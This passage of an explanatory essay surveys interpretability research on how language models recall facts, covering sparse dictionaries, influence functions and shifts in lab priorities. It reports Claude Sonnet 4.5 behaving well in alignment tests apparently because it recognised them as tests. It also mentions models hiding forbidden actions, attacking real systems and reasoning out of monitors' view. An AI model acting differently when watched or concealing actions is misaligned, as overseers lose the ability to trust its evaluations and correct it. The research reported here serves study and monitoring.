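Nanda and colleagues treated their lack of progress as evidence against trying to reverse-engineer everything in a model, but not against interpretability in general. In a later review of the study, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and considered them a useful reason to move away from that goal. Nanda also drew on other evidence for this conclusion and suggested alternatives such as transcoders. Later work found that transcoders have their own difficulties with this kind of computation.

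In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a wider change of direction that the team had made over the previous year. It recommends choosing problems relevant to safety and judging methods by their results on concrete tasks. Its reasons include the persistent reconstruction error of sparse dictionaries and the tendency of models to compensate when an experimenter removes a component. The team had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and cites the features for known and unknown entities as an example.

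One of the post's main examples is about a model's awareness of being tested, not its recall of facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They did not need to know how the model detected a test. The example supports Google DeepMind's claim that partial understanding can be enough, but the researchers already suspected the specific property they were looking for, which would not be true in a search for unknown facts.

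Cammarata is more hopeful about ambitious interpretability. The essay reports that ordinary improvements to an older image model's architecture made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. This is good evidence that some networks are harder to interpret than they need to be. But the names of athletes who play the same sport need not share any features, unlike images of cats, which share many. If the argument about incompressible tables is right, readable neurons would still leave us with a very long list of facts.

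Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. In the priorities update of December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it, but these are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Such monitors are increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

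The team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what a model represented when it acted, and how it looked up a name would rarely matter. The two laboratories therefore now agree on what to do first, but this is mostly agreement about priorities and only weak evidence that nobody can explain fact lookup.

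### Asking where a fact came from

Another approach skips the model's internal steps and asks which training documents taught it a fact. *Influence functions*, a method from statistics, estimate how the trained model would differ if one document had counted slightly more in training. Let L(z) be the model's loss on document z, and let f be the log probability of "basketball" after the prompt about Michael Jordan. The influence of z on the answer is

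influence(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on z fastest. Training on z moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. If that movement also makes "basketball" more likely, the influence is positive. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Its inverse reduces the effect of z along directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

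For Pythia 2.8B, H would have 2.8 billion rows and as many columns, so in practice one has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large language models, and it requires the training data, which is public for Pythia but not for most commercial models.

Influence functions could help determine which of the 1,500 answers were memorised, which the circuit analysis left open. If the model learned an athlete's sport as a fact, the most influential documents should mention that athlete. If it guessed from the sound of the name, those documents might instead be about other people with similar names. The distinction would probably be clearest for obscure athletes. For Michael Jordan, thousands of documents state his sport, so each would have very little influence on its own.
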